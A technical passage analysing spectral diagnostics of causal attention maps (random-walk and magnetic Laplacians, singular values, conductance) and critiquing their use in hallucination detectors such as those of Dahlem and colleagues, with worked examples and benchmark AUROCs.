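A′ = αA + (1 − α)E/n

where E is a matrix of ones. The walker follows the attention weights with probability α and otherwise jumps to one of the n tokens at random. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, recommend this adjustment for attention maps and use the stationary distribution to rank tokens by importance. They work mainly with image models, in which patches of the image can attend to one another in both directions.

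With restarts, every token can reach every other, and Chung's Laplacian exists. The three-token map gives these values:

| α | Share of "The" | Share of "cat" | Share of "slept" | Conductance h | λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restarts) | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.85 | 0.864 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.636 | 0.731 |
| 0.50 | 0.604 | 0.221 | 0.175 | 0.508 | 0.840 |

Unlike the eigenvalues of A, these numbers depend on how each token divides its attention. Restarts also guarantee every token a share of at least (1 − α)/n. Chung shows that without this minimum, both the shares and λ₁ can become exponentially small, even in a strongly connected graph.

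However, the results now partly reflect the restarts. The first token has no outgoing edges of its own, so all the flow from it to later tokens comes from restarts. In a stationary walk, this flow must equal the flow back to the first token. The conductance of the cut around the first token therefore depends heavily on α, which the analyst chooses. In the table, more frequent restarts lower the conductance and raise λ₁, so the bottleneck gets worse by the first measure and better by the second. A monitor could still use λ₁ as a feature if it kept α fixed, but could not interpret the value as a property of the model alone.

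Even with restarts, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix still reflect only the self-attention weights. A′ has the eigenvalue 1, and its other eigenvalues are the other eigenvalues of A multiplied by α. For α = 0.85, the example gives 1, 0.2125 and 0.085, where the last two are the self-attention weights of "cat" and "slept" multiplied by 0.85.

### The random-walk Laplacian

A simpler option is to skip the stationary distribution and use I − A, the random-walk Laplacian. If x assigns a number to every token, then the entry of (I − A)x for token i is

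Σ A_ij (x_i − x_j)

This is the difference between token i's number and the attention-weighted average of the numbers of the tokens it attends to. The matrix as a whole contains the full pattern of attention. But it is triangular like A, so its eigenvalues are only the values 1 − A_ii, each the share of token i's attention that goes to earlier tokens. In the example they are 0, 0.75 and 0.90. Unlike the eigenvalues that Binkowski and colleagues use in LapEigvals, they do not involve sink scores.

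In *Normalized graph Laplacians for directed graphs*, Bauer (2011) develops the theory of these Laplacians for graphs that need not be strongly connected. He proves that the spectrum is the union of the spectra of the strongly connected components. With self-loops removed, a graph with non-negative weights has no eigenvalues other than 0 and 1 exactly when it is acyclic, meaning no directed path returns to its starting point.

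If an analyst removes each token's attention to itself from a causal attention map and rescales each row to sum to 1, the resulting graph is acyclic. For any text of n tokens, Bauer's Laplacian then has one eigenvalue of 0, for the first token, and n − 1 eigenvalues of 1. The spectrum correctly indicates that the graph is acyclic, but the causal mask already guarantees this.

The same problem affects the use of the second-largest eigenvalue of A. Erel and colleagues found that image-model heads with a high value are more useful for dividing an image into regions. A high value there indicates groups of patches within which the walker tends to stay. In a causal map, the second-largest eigenvalue is the largest self-attention weight after the first token. A single token with a self-attention weight of 0.95 is enough to produce the value 0.95, even if the map has no groups.

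### Non-normality

Eigenvalues can also mislead about what happens when a model applies a map repeatedly. Compare two maps on three tokens. In the direct map, tokens 2 and 3 each give 0.9 of their attention to token 1 and 0.1 to themselves. In the relay map, each of them gives 0.9 to the token just before it:

| | Direct: 1 | 2 | 3 | Relay: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
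| **2** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both have the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Yet the weight that token 3 gives to token 1 after several applications differs:

| Applications | Direct | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.972 |

The gap widens as the sequence gets longer. In a relay of 11 tokens, nothing from token 1 reaches token 11 until the tenth application, while the direct map delivers 99% in two applications. Both maps still have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1.

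This can happen because the maps are non-normal. A real matrix M is normal if MMᵀ = MᵀM, or equivalently, if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors (possibly complex). Applying a normal matrix k times can stretch a vector by a factor of up to |λ|ᵏ, where λ is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. For other matrices, eigenvalues determine the growth rate only in the long run. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that such a matrix can stretch vectors temporarily even when all its eigenvalues indicate decay.

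No causal map of more than one token is normal. The top-left entry of AAᵀ is the sum of squares along the first row, which is 1. The top-left entry of AᵀA is the sum of squares down the first column, which exceeds 1 because later tokens also attend to the first. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) argues on this basis that eigenvalues are the wrong tool for a network of finite depth. (Powers of a single map are an idealisation, since a real model has a different map in each layer.)

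A theorem in Chung's paper places λ₁ between 1 − max|ρ| and 1 − max Re ρ, where ρ runs over the eigenvalues of P other than 1 and Re denotes the real part. Non-normality can make the lower bound fail. In the restarted example with α = 0.85, both bounds are 1 − 0.2125 = 0.7875, but λ₁ is 0.731, so the upper bound holds and the lower one does not. The proof of the lower bound uses a step that is valid for normal matrices but not in general.

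Singular values are one remedy. The first token is absorbing in both maps, so it helps to remove it and compare what remains:

| Tokens 2 and 3 only | Eigenvalues | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Relay | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.911, 0.011 |

The largest singular value reveals the strong link from token 3 to token 2, but it is less informative about repeated applications of the relay. Squaring 0.911 gives an upper limit of 0.83 for the stretch over two applications, while the true figure is 0.18. The eigenvalues would give 0.01. Singular values also don't automatically measure bottlenecks. Ruotolo and Vadhan prove a Cheeger-like inequality for them in *Singular values versus expansion in directed and undirected graphs*, but it requires every node to have equal incoming and outgoing weight. A causal map meets this condition only if every token attends only to itself.

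Pseudospectra help describe what happens when a matrix M is applied more than once but finitely many times. The ε-pseudospectrum of M is the set of complex numbers z for which the smallest singular value of zI − M is below ε. Equivalently, it is the set of all eigenvalues M could have after a change of size less than ε. For a normal matrix, such a change moves the eigenvalues by less than ε. In the relay of 11 tokens, the block for tokens 2 to 11 has ten eigenvalues, all equal to 0.1. Adding an edge of weight 0.000001 from token 2 to token 11 moves all ten to a circle of radius 0.23 around 0.1. Adding the same edge to the direct map does not change its eigenvalues.

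This sensitivity also causes numerical errors. *Spectral properties of random perturbations of non-normal Toeplitz matrices* (2025) reports that Mathematica failed to find the eigenvalues of a non-normal matrix with 1,000 rows. A monitor can avoid the problem for causal maps, which are triangular, by reading the eigenvalues off the diagonal. This does not work for related matrices that are no longer triangular.

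The Kreiss constant condenses the pseudospectra into one number. *Transient Reserves* gives its definition,

K(A) = sup (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

where the supremum is over all complex z with |z| > 1 and the double bars denote the largest singular value. K(A) is never greater than the largest stretch that any number of applications can produce. For an unmodified causal map, however, it turns out to be √n whatever the weights. As z approaches 1, the expression tends to the largest singular value of the limiting map, in which every token gives all its weight to the first. That value is √n, and no power of a matrix with non-negative rows summing to 1 can exceed it. The Kreiss constant of a raw map therefore measures only the length of the text, and the analyst has to remove the first token's contribution before using it.

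The theory of absorbing Markov chains makes this removal systematic. Let Q be the part of the map that covers the other tokens. The fundamental matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each token before the walker is absorbed. Starting from token 3, the walker takes an average of 1.11 steps to be absorbed in the direct map and 2.22 in the relay. In the 11-token relay, it takes an average of 11.1 steps from the last token. *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (2024) uses this matrix in a method for reducing hallucinations in language models. The matrix's entries summarize indirect attention well, but its eigenvalues are 1/(1 − A_ii), which again depend only on the diagonal of A.

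### The magnetic Laplacian

The magnetic Laplacian stores direction in complex numbers. Its diagonal holds the degrees of the symmetrised graph without self-loops, and its entry for two different tokens j and k is

L_jk = −½ (A_jk e^(iθ) + A_kj e^(−iθ))

where i is the imaginary unit and θ is an angle that the analyst chooses. Multiplying by e^(iθ) rotates a complex number by θ, so following an edge turns it one way and going against the edge turns it back. At θ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary Laplacian of the symmetrised map. The matrix equals its own conjugate transpose, so its eigenvalues are real. *MagNet* (2021), which uses this Laplacian in a neural network for directed graphs, includes a proof that they are never negative.

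Reversing every edge replaces A by Aᵀ. This swaps A_jk and A_kj in the formula, which has the same effect as changing the sign of θ. The new matrix is therefore the complex conjugate of the old one. If Lv = λv, taking the conjugate of both sides gives

L̄ v̄ = λ v̄

because λ is real. The reversed graph has exactly the same eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are the conjugates of the original ones.

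So the eigenvectors can still distinguish a graph from its reversal. *MagNet* shows this for a star graph, in which every edge joins an outer node to a central one. The eigenvalues are the same whether the edges point inwards or outwards, but in the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0, the centre's entry is rotated by θ relative to the others in one case and by −θ in the other.

Reversing only some of the edges can change the eigenvalues. *Magnetic Eigenmaps for the Visualization of Directed Networks* (2016) shows that edge directions affect the eigenvalues through the total rotation around each closed loop. For example, suppose a graph has three nodes, with edges of weight 1 from c to b, from b to a and from c to a. Going from c to b to a and back to c follows two edges and opposes one, so the total rotation is θ. Reversing the edge between c and a creates a directed cycle with a total rotation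 of 3θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 60° | θ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acyclic triangle** | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.06, 1.17, 1.77 | 0.13, 1, 1.87 |
| **Directed cycle** | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.13, 1, 1.87 |

The eigenvalues of the two graphs differ clearly at 60° but coincide again at 90°, because a rotation of 270° is the same as one of −90°. The choice of θ therefore matters, and the best value in *MagNet*'s experiments varied from task to task.

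If a graph has no cycles other than self-loops when edge directions are ignored, its magnetic eigenvalues equal the ordinary ones for every θ. In an extreme form of attention sink, every token attends only to itself and the first token. The head's graph is then a star, which has no such cycles, so its magnetic spectrum contains no information about direction.

In a causal attention map, every edge points backwards, so the rotation pattern is the same for every text. The magnetic Laplacian is then the ordinary symmetrised Laplacian with entries below the diagonal multiplied by e^(iθ) and entries above it by e^(−iθ). Its eigenvalues may respond differently to the weights and could be useful as additional features, but the matrix contains no information beyond what is in the symmetrised map and the mask.

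*Path Laplacian Encodings for Directed Graphs* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs no angle. It builds one Laplacian on the nodes and another on the edges, using the directed two-step paths. For a graph without two-way edges, the first is the ordinary Laplacian of the symmetrised graph. The second accounts for direction, but the construction uses only whether each edge is present, not its weight. After a softmax every allowed edge is present, so all causal maps of the same length would have the same edge Laplacian. An analyst would have to discard weak edges or develop a weighted version. Size is also an obstacle, because the edge Laplacian needs a row for each edge, and a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 edges between different tokens.

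### Symmetrisation under a known mask

*Path Laplacian Encodings for Directed Graphs* warns that replacing directed edges with undirected ones can destroy information. For example, if two tokens can attend to each other, averaging their weights gives the same result for 0.4 and 0.2 as for 0.2 and 0.4. A causal mask removes this ambiguity because one of the two weights is always zero.

Write S = (A + Aᵀ)/2. For a token i and an earlier token j, S_ij is half of A_ij, so one recovers the original weight by doubling it:

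A_ij = 2S_ij for j < i,  A_ii = S_ii,  A_ij = 0 for j > i

In the three-token example, doubling the symmetrised weights of 0.375, 0.30 and 0.15 recovers the original weights of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30. To recover the original attention matrix, the analyst needs to know only the order of the tokens. The Laplacian D − S is also enough, although self-attention cancels out of it. Its off-diagonal entries give all the weights between different tokens, and each token's self-attention is 1 minus the sum of its weights on other tokens.

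Information is lost when the analyst keeps the eigenvalues and discards the eigenvectors, since reconstructing the Laplacian exactly requires both. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the eigenvalues provide at most 999 informative numbers, compared with 499,500 free numbers in the attention map. The eigenvalues also do not depend on the order of the tokens, so the mask no longer helps.

For example, suppose "slept" gives 0.30 of its attention to "The" and 0.60 to "cat" instead of the reverse. This pattern is linguistically different because the verb now attends mainly to its subject. But exchanging the labels of "The" and "cat" turns one symmetrised graph into the other (apart from the self-loops), so both maps have the same Laplacian eigenvalues, 0, 0.63 and 1.02. The magnetic eigenvalues also agree for every θ, because the exchange only changes the total rotation around the triangle from θ to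 −θ. The sink scores do differ, with the score of "The" falling from 0.78 to 0.68.

This loss is separate from the inability to distinguish a map from its transpose, which Dahlem and colleagues prove for a broad class of spectral diagnostics. In the transpose of a causal map, tokens attend to later tokens. The mask prevents this, so a monitor of a causal model never has to distinguish the two.

### Noël's robustness checks

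*Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025) tests whether conclusions from a symmetrised map hold under a different Laplacian. The study compares active and passive sentences in 20 languages, using Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-Mini and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Its main measure is the change in the Fiedler value from active to passive, averaged over layers 2 to 5. The largest change was −0.446, for English sentences in Phi-3-Mini. In that model, the change was −0.134 for French and within about 0.02 of zero for the other languages.

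Noël repeated the analysis with the random-walk Laplacian I − A and with a magnetic Laplacian at θ = 0.2 radians. In both cases the change had the same sign and first peaked in the same layer, and its size stayed within 15% of the original. Varying θ between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference.

These checks provide less independent evidence than they may appear to. Noël does not use the eigenvalues of I − A directly, which would have been one minus each self-attention weight. Instead, the study first symmetrises the matrix:

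½ [(I − A) + (I − A)ᵀ] = I − S

The standard analysis uses D − S, which differs from I − S only on the diagonal. The check therefore tests how degrees are treated but keeps the same symmetrised weights. The agreement is still informative because the diagonal can matter a good deal. In the three-token example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.63 for D − S and 0.90 for I − S.

The magnetic check keeps edge direction but encodes it with a small rotation. A rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11°) reduces the real part of each off-diagonal entry by only 2% and adds an imaginary part of about 20% of the entry's size. For the acyclic triangle, this rotation lowers the second-smallest eigenvalue from 1.5 to 1.44. Even 0.5 radians (about 29°) is well below the 60° at which the two triangles had clearly different spectra.

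The study also compares two ways of normalising the symmetrised graph, I − D⁻¹S and I − D^−½ S D^−½. These matrices always have the same eigenvalues, so the results had to agree, and any difference in the computed values must come from rounding or the implementation.

Noël's results therefore support the claim that the change in the Fiedler value does not depend on one particular normalisation. Noël did not test whether the direction of attention matters. All three models use a causal mask, so symmetrisation was not the step that lost the information.

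## Singular values, bottlenecks and the direction of information flow

The singular values of an attention map depend on the attention between different tokens, so they can reflect a bottleneck that does not affect the eigenvalues of a causal map. Dahlem and colleagues (2026) rescale the map so that a theorem connects its second singular value to bottlenecks. They also prove that no summary of this kind can distinguish the rescaled map from its transpose. The proof is sound, but the result matters less for causal models than it first appears, and it does not cover every detector they apply it to.

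### A graph of queries and keys

In a head, each token gives attention as a query and receives it as a key. Dahlem and colleagues represent each token as two nodes in the graph, one for each role, so a text of n tokens gives 2n nodes. Each edge is undirected and joins a query node i to a key node j with weight A_ij.

This construction avoids the problem that the causal mask creates for Chung's Laplacian. Every query gives some weight to the first token, so the graph is connected. A random walker can always go back along the edge it arrived on, so no token is absorbing. The theory of ordinary undirected graphs therefore applies without random restarts.

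The degree of a query is its row sum, which is 1. The degree of key j is its column sum c_j, the total attention that token j receives. The degree-normalised operator M divides each weight by the square roots of the two degrees:

M_ij = A_ij / √c_j

In the three-token example the column sums are 2.35, 0.55 and 0.10, which gives this operator:

| | The | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.652 | 0 | 0 |
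| **cat** | 0.489 | 0.337 | 0 |
| **slept** | 0.391 | 0.405 | 0.316 |

The largest singular value of M is exactly 1 for every text, so the second, σ₂, is the first that carries information. Here σ₂ is 0.408 and the third singular value is 0.171. A σ₂ near 1 means the queries fall into groups that attend to largely separate keys. σ₂ is 0 when all queries distribute their attention identically.

For each singular value σ of M, the normalised Laplacian of the query–key graph has the eigenvalues 1 − σ and 1 + σ. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore 0, and its second-smallest, 1 − σ₂, corresponds to the Fiedler value of an ordinary graph.

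### Conductance

For each way of splitting the 2n nodes into two sides, we divide the total weight of the edges between the sides by the total degree of the smaller side. The conductance φ is the lowest of these ratios.

In the three-token example, the worst division separates both copies of "The" from everything else. The edges crossing it are the attention from "cat" and "slept" to "The", which adds up to 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35. The two copies of "The" have a total degree of 3.35, and the other four nodes have 2.65. Dividing 1.35 by the smaller total, 2.65, gives φ = 0.509.

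The Cheeger inequality for this graph is

φ²/2 ≤ 1 − σ₂ ≤ 2φ

In the example, the inequality gives 0.130 ≤ 0.592 ≤ 1.019. These limits are wide. If σ₂ is 0.8, the inequality guarantees only that the conductance φ lies between 0.10 and 0.63, so σ₂ rules out extreme values of φ but doesn't determine it.

Finding φ exactly is NP-hard, so Dahlem and colleagues use an estimate, φ̂. They sort the nodes by their entries in the second pair of singular vectors, try each cut between consecutive nodes in this order, and keep the lowest ratio. In their tests on random comparison graphs, the estimate stayed within a factor of two of φ, but this is not guaranteed in general.

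Conductance separates the direct and relay maps, which have the same eigenvalues. In the direct map, every later token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token. In the relay, each token gives 0.9 to the one just before it. With 11 tokens, the direct map has a conductance of 0.82. The relay's is at most 0.083, because a single edge, of weight 0.9, connects the first five tokens to the last six.

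### Temporal cuts and the floor of 1/5

A temporal cut divides the text at one point and puts both copies of the first t tokens on one side. These tokens can attend only to one another. If C is the total attention that later tokens give them, the earlier side has a total degree of 2t + C and the later side 2(n − t) − C. The conductance of the cut is therefore

C / min(2t + C, 2(n − t) − C)

Dahlem and colleagues apply this to uniform causal attention, in which token i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and to each earlier token. In this case, C = t(1/(t+1) + … + 1/n). They prove that every temporal cut has a conductance of at least 1/5, however long the text is.

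The proof has two cases. If the earlier side is the smaller, its total degree is at most n, so t is at most n/2. The sum in brackets then has at least n/2 terms, each at least 1/n, so C is at least t/2 and the conductance is at least 0.5/2.5 = 1/5.

If the later side is smaller, the conductance is at least 1/5 when C is at least (n − t)/3. Every term of the sum is at least 1/n, so C is at least t(n − t)/n, which is at least (n − t)/3 when t is at least n/3. When t is less than n/3, the later side can be smaller only if C is at least n − 2t, which is more than (n − t)/3.

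The bound of 1/5 is below the actual minimum conductance of a temporal cut. In a long text, the minimum is about 0.364, at a cut about 32% of the way through. In a three-token text, it is 0.294.

With window attention, in which a token attends only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, conductance can fall far below 1/5. Only the w − 1 tokens just after a cut can attend across it. With a window of 10 in a text of 1,000 tokens, their attention across a cut in the middle totals 4.5, so the conductance is 4.5/995.5, or about 0.0045. The conductance of a balanced cut falls in proportion to w/n. In a long text, any window shorter than about 40% of the text has a temporal cut with conductance below 1/5.

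The floor describes an idealised head and covers only temporal cuts. Uniform attention has cuts with lower conductance if we divide the queries and keys at different points. For example, grouping the first 45% of queries with the first 22% of keys in a long text gives a conductance of about 0.25, compared with a minimum of 0.364 for temporal cuts.

Real heads often fall below the floor. Dahlem and colleagues computed the lowest temporal cut for every head and layer on samples from three benchmarks. The ranges below span these benchmarks.

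| Model | Mean conductance of the lowest temporal cut | Share below 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43–0.45 | 18–19% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.17–0.29 | 45–63% |
| Flan-T5 decoder | 0.09–0.11 | 80–82% |

They accordingly treat the floor as a benchmark against which to compare architectures, and a head below it is not necessarily faulty.

They describe low conductance as attention concentrated on too few tokens. This fits a narrow window but not an attention sink. Suppose every query gives at least a share c of its attention to the same key, and consider the side of any cut that does not contain that key. If that side has q queries, at most (1 − c)q of their attention weight stays there. Each unit that stays also adds a unit to the degrees of the keys on that side, so the conductance of the cut is at least c/(2 − c). A head that always sends a third of its attention to the start marker therefore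 has a conductance of at least 1/5 on every cut, temporal or not. The shared sink connects the queries to one another, while low conductance indicates groups of tokens that attend to separate parts of the text. Strong sinks may be one reason the average for GPT-2 is higher than the 0.364 of uniform attention.

### Orientation-blindness

Dahlem and colleagues prove that any diagnostic that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part (M + Mᵀ)/2, gives the same value for M and its transpose Mᵀ. Transposing M reverses every edge of attention, so they call these diagnostics orientation-blind.

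Transposing M does not change its singular values. In the query–key graph, transposing turns each query into a key and each key into a query. This only swaps the names of the two sides, and a graph's spectrum does not depend on the names of its nodes. The symmetric part is also unchanged, because M + Mᵀ and Mᵀ + M are the same matrix. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge that the algebra is classical and present its consequences for attention monitors as their contribution.

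In a two-token example, token 1 attends only to itself, while token 2 places 0.8 of its attention on token 1 and 0.2 on itself. The column sums are 1.8 and 0.2, and M has rows (0.745, 0) and (0.596, 0.447). The transpose of M has rows (0.745, 0.596) and (0, 0.447), so the link now runs from token 1 to token 2. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0.333, and both symmetric parts have eigenvalues of 0.930 and 0.263.

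The second result in the analysis limits how strongly any diagnostic can react to a reversal, including diagnostics that are not orientation-blind. Define the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm), and suppose that a diagnostic F changes by at most L times the size of any change in M. Then

|F(M) − F(Mᵀ)| ≤ 2L ‖(M − Mᵀ)/2‖

since reversing M changes it by exactly M − Mᵀ. A nearly symmetric map therefore leaves little for a directional diagnostic to detect. The bound is the best possible, because a diagnostic that measures how well a map aligns with the template M − Mᵀ attains it.

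### The asymmetry coefficient G

Dahlem and colleagues turn the right-hand side of this bound into a diagnostic. The asymmetry coefficient G is the size of the antisymmetric part of M, (M − Mᵀ)/2, divided by the size of M. G is 0 when M is symmetric and 1 when transposing M changes the sign of every entry, which cannot happen if M has no negative entries. In the two-token example, G is 0.40.

G measures the size of the asymmetry but not its direction. The transpose has an antisymmetric part of the same size with the opposite sign, so its G is also 0.40. Recovering the direction requires a signed statistic, such as the alignment with a chosen template. Dahlem and colleagues tried one in an exploratory evaluation and found that it adds information in some settings but does not work as a general detector.

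The meaning of G depends on whether the model has a causal mask. In an encoder, whose tokens can attend in both directions, symmetric attention is normal. A causal attention map is symmetric only if it is diagonal, so a G of 0 means that every token attends only to itself, which Dahlem and colleagues call temporal isolation.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, studied the weight matrices that heads use to compute attention scores. They found that training a model to predict the next token makes these matrices directional, while bidirectional training makes them more symmetric. Starting an encoder with symmetric weights improved its performance on language tasks. These findings concern the weights, whereas the mask alone is enough to make a causal attention map asymmetric.

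In fact, the mask makes G a measure of self-attention. For every pair of different tokens in a causal map, one of the two entries is zero, so the antisymmetric part contains half of the other entry twice, with opposite signs. Adding up the squares gives

G² = ½ × (squared weight off the diagonal) / (total squared weight)

G is 0.48 for the three-token example. Its maximum is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a map with no self-attention. In Pythia-160M, Dahlem and colleagues found values of about 0.5 to 0.65, which means that 50% to 85% of the squared weight of M lies off the diagonal. Two causal maps with the same diagonal entries in M and the same total squared weight always have the same G, whichever earlier tokens receive the attention.

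### How far the theorem reaches

As with symmetrised maps, the causal mask rules out the transpose of any non-diagonal map when the token order is known. Discarding the order does not create a confusable pair either. Transposing a causal map and reversing the token order gives another lower triangular matrix, but its row sums are the column sums of the original map, so it is an attention map only if those are all 1. The first token attends only to itself, with weight 1, so any attention to it from a later token would push its column sum above 1. The same argument then applies to each later token in turn, so the only map that meets the condition is the one in which every token attends only to itself.

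In a bidirectional model, an attention map and its transpose can both be valid attention maps. Suppose three tokens are arranged in a circle, and each gives 0.8 of its attention to the next token, 0.1 to the previous one and 0.1 to itself. Reversing the circle transposes the map. Both maps have singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the same conductance. The transpose is valid only when each column of the original sums to 1, as it does here. A strong sink's column sums to more than 1, so a map that has one cannot be transposed into another attention map.

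A causal monitor can miss which earlier token receives the attention. In the earlier example of Anna's and Ben's ages, one map retrieves the right ages and the other swaps them. The singular values of the raw maps differed slightly, but after degree normalisation all four are the same for both maps, with σ₂ at 0.694. G and the conductance of every temporal cut are also the same. Both maps point backwards throughout, so orientation does not explain this failure.

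The theorem's list of affected detectors also needs a correction. Dahlem and colleagues include LapEigvals on the grounds that it uses the Laplacian of a symmetrised graph. But Binkowski and colleagues define their Laplacian on the original triangular map and compute its degrees from column sums. Transposing the map turns columns into rows, and the features change:

| | The | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
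| **LapEigvals, original map** | −0.217 | 0.025 | 0 |
| **LapEigvals, transposed map** | 0 | 0.250 | 0.233 |

In the transposed map, every column sums to 1 and the column of token i has i non-zero entries, so each feature becomes 1/i minus the token's self-attention and loses the information about sinks. LapEigvals is therefore not transpose-invariant, so the theorem does not apply to it. Dahlem and colleagues describe the method elsewhere in the same paper as using D − A on raw attention matrices, which matches the original definition but not the symmetrised one.

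Lookback Lens is not transpose-invariant either, although they make a similar claim about it. This detector compares how much attention a generated token gives to the prompt and to the response. According to Binkowski and colleagues' paper on SinkProbe, it divides each generated token's average attention to response tokens by the sum of that average and the token's average attention to prompt tokens. Transposing the attention map replaces the attention that the generated token gives to the prompt with the attention that the prompt gives to it, which the mask sets to zero. The ratio then becomes 1 for every generated token, whatever it was before.

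The claim does hold for LLM-Check's attention score, since transposing a matrix does not change its diagonal. EigenTrack and LLM-Check's hidden-state score use covariance matrices, which are already symmetric. Dahlem and colleagues note that the theorem does not really constrain these two methods, because they do not analyse the attention map.

### Experiments on hallucination benchmarks

Dahlem and colleagues tested the diagnostics with forced scoring. They joined each prompt to a reference response from the benchmark, passed the text through the model once and recorded the attention maps. The experiments therefore measure how a model processes true and false text that it did not write, which may differ from what happens when the model itself makes an error.

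The main models are small and fairly old: GPT-2 and Pythia-160M (decoders), BERT (an encoder) and Flan-T5 (an encoder-decoder). The benchmarks are HaluEval, TruthfulQA and MedHallu, a collection of medical questions and answers. Dahlem and colleagues computed three capacity features from each text: the average φ̂ of the top quarter of heads ranked by φ̂, the average φ̂ of the bottom quarter, and the standard deviation of σ₂ across heads. They report length-controlled AUROCs, which remove what response length alone would predict.

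They give the range for the capacity features as 0.62 to 0.84. Those are the lowest and highest of the three features for Pythia-160M on HaluEval, and most other combinations did worse. The best of the three features for each combination was as follows:

| Model | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
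| Flan-T5, decoder self-attention | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Flan-T5, cross-attention | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

In cross-attention, the decoder's tokens attend to the encoder's tokens. A capacity feature outscored both LLM-Check and EigenTrack in only four of these fifteen combinations.

Dahlem and colleagues also use the labels to choose whether high or low values indicate a hallucination, so they report an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6. They state that this figure measures the strength of a signal, and that a working detector would need labelled examples to set its direction and threshold.

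The signal persists on HaluEval in newer models, where the capacity features reached between 0.66 and 0.79 across SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Results were again weaker on the other two benchmarks. A logistic regression on all three capacity features of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.721 on HaluEval, 0.609 on TruthfulQA and 0.547 on MedHallu.

Dahlem and colleagues suggest that the near-chance results on TruthfulQA reflect a lack of knowledge, which need not disturb the flow of attention. They also mention that TruthfulQA responses are short, with a median of 10 tokens, which could hide a real disturbance. Shortness alone is an unconvincing explanation, since HaluEval responses are even shorter, with a median of 7 tokens. But length is also hardest to control for on HaluEval, because its short responses are almost never hallucinated and its long ones almost always are. Part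 of the contrast between the two benchmarks may therefore come from an inflated result on HaluEval.

G mostly did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.63 in most combinations and 0.54 to 0.65 on the newer models. The exceptions were on HaluEval, where it reached 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.78 for the Flan-T5 decoder. The Pythia-160M result did not recur in other sizes of Pythia or in the newer models, and Dahlem and colleagues regard it as a peculiarity of that model.

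Adding G to a probe on the capacity features raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average. The gain was statistically significant in five of fifteen combinations. Three of these were with Pythia-160M, and a fourth was in the cross-attention of Flan-T5, where the matrices are rectangular and G is not properly defined. Dahlem and colleagues interpret such gains as information about direction. But for the decoders, G depends on the balance between self-attention and attention to other tokens, so the probe may only have gained a measure of self-attention.

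### The change of sign between benchmarks

Low conductance indicates hallucination on HaluEval, whereas high conductance indicates it on MedHallu. On HaluEval, 47.5% of the hallucinated responses were in the lowest third of the conductance range, and on MedHallu, 45.1% were in the highest third. Both figures would be about 33% if conductance were unrelated to the labels.

For Pythia-160M, the mean conductance of hallucinated responses was 2.6 standard deviations below that of factual ones on HaluEval, but only 0.3 standard deviations above it on MedHallu. The reduction on HaluEval appeared in all 12 layers, while the increase on MedHallu was mainly in the middle ones. Average attention entropy, a simpler measure of how widely tokens spread their attention, hardly differed between factual and hallucinated responses on HaluEval.

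Dahlem and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that attention can fail either by becoming trapped in separate groups of tokens, which lowers conductance, or by spreading too broadly, which raises it. The contrast between window and uniform attention proves that the causal mask allows both extremes, but not that either one causes errors. The opposite reversal would have been equally consistent with the mathematics.

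Response length alone could explain why hallucinated responses have lower conductance on HaluEval and higher conductance on MedHallu. A head with a fixed window has lower conductance in a longer text, and hallucinated responses are longer than factual ones on HaluEval (a correlation of 0.70) and slightly shorter on MedHallu (−0.21). Some signal remains after controlling for length, but its direction was consistent across groups of similar length in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

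In either case, a threshold set on one benchmark can fail badly on another. An operator who learned on HaluEval to flag low conductance would tend to flag the sound answers on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 labelled examples are enough to establish whether to flag low or high conductance in a new domain. Those examples do not help if a single stream of text contains both types of failure and the monitor cannot identify each answer's domain.

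### The degree-preserving null test

Conductance and σ₂ depend on both how much attention each token receives and which tokens it comes from. To separate these effects, Dahlem and colleagues compared each real attention map with randomised versions that keep the degrees but rearrange the connections. They expressed the real value in standard deviations from the mean of the randomised values and measured how well this score separated hallucinated from factual responses.

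The AUROC for conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, while the AUROC for the second singular value, σ₂, stayed between 0.72 and 0.80. Conductance had therefore worked mostly because it reflected the distribution of received attention, and a detector could get much the same information from sink scores with less computation. σ₂ also contained information about which queries attend to which keys.

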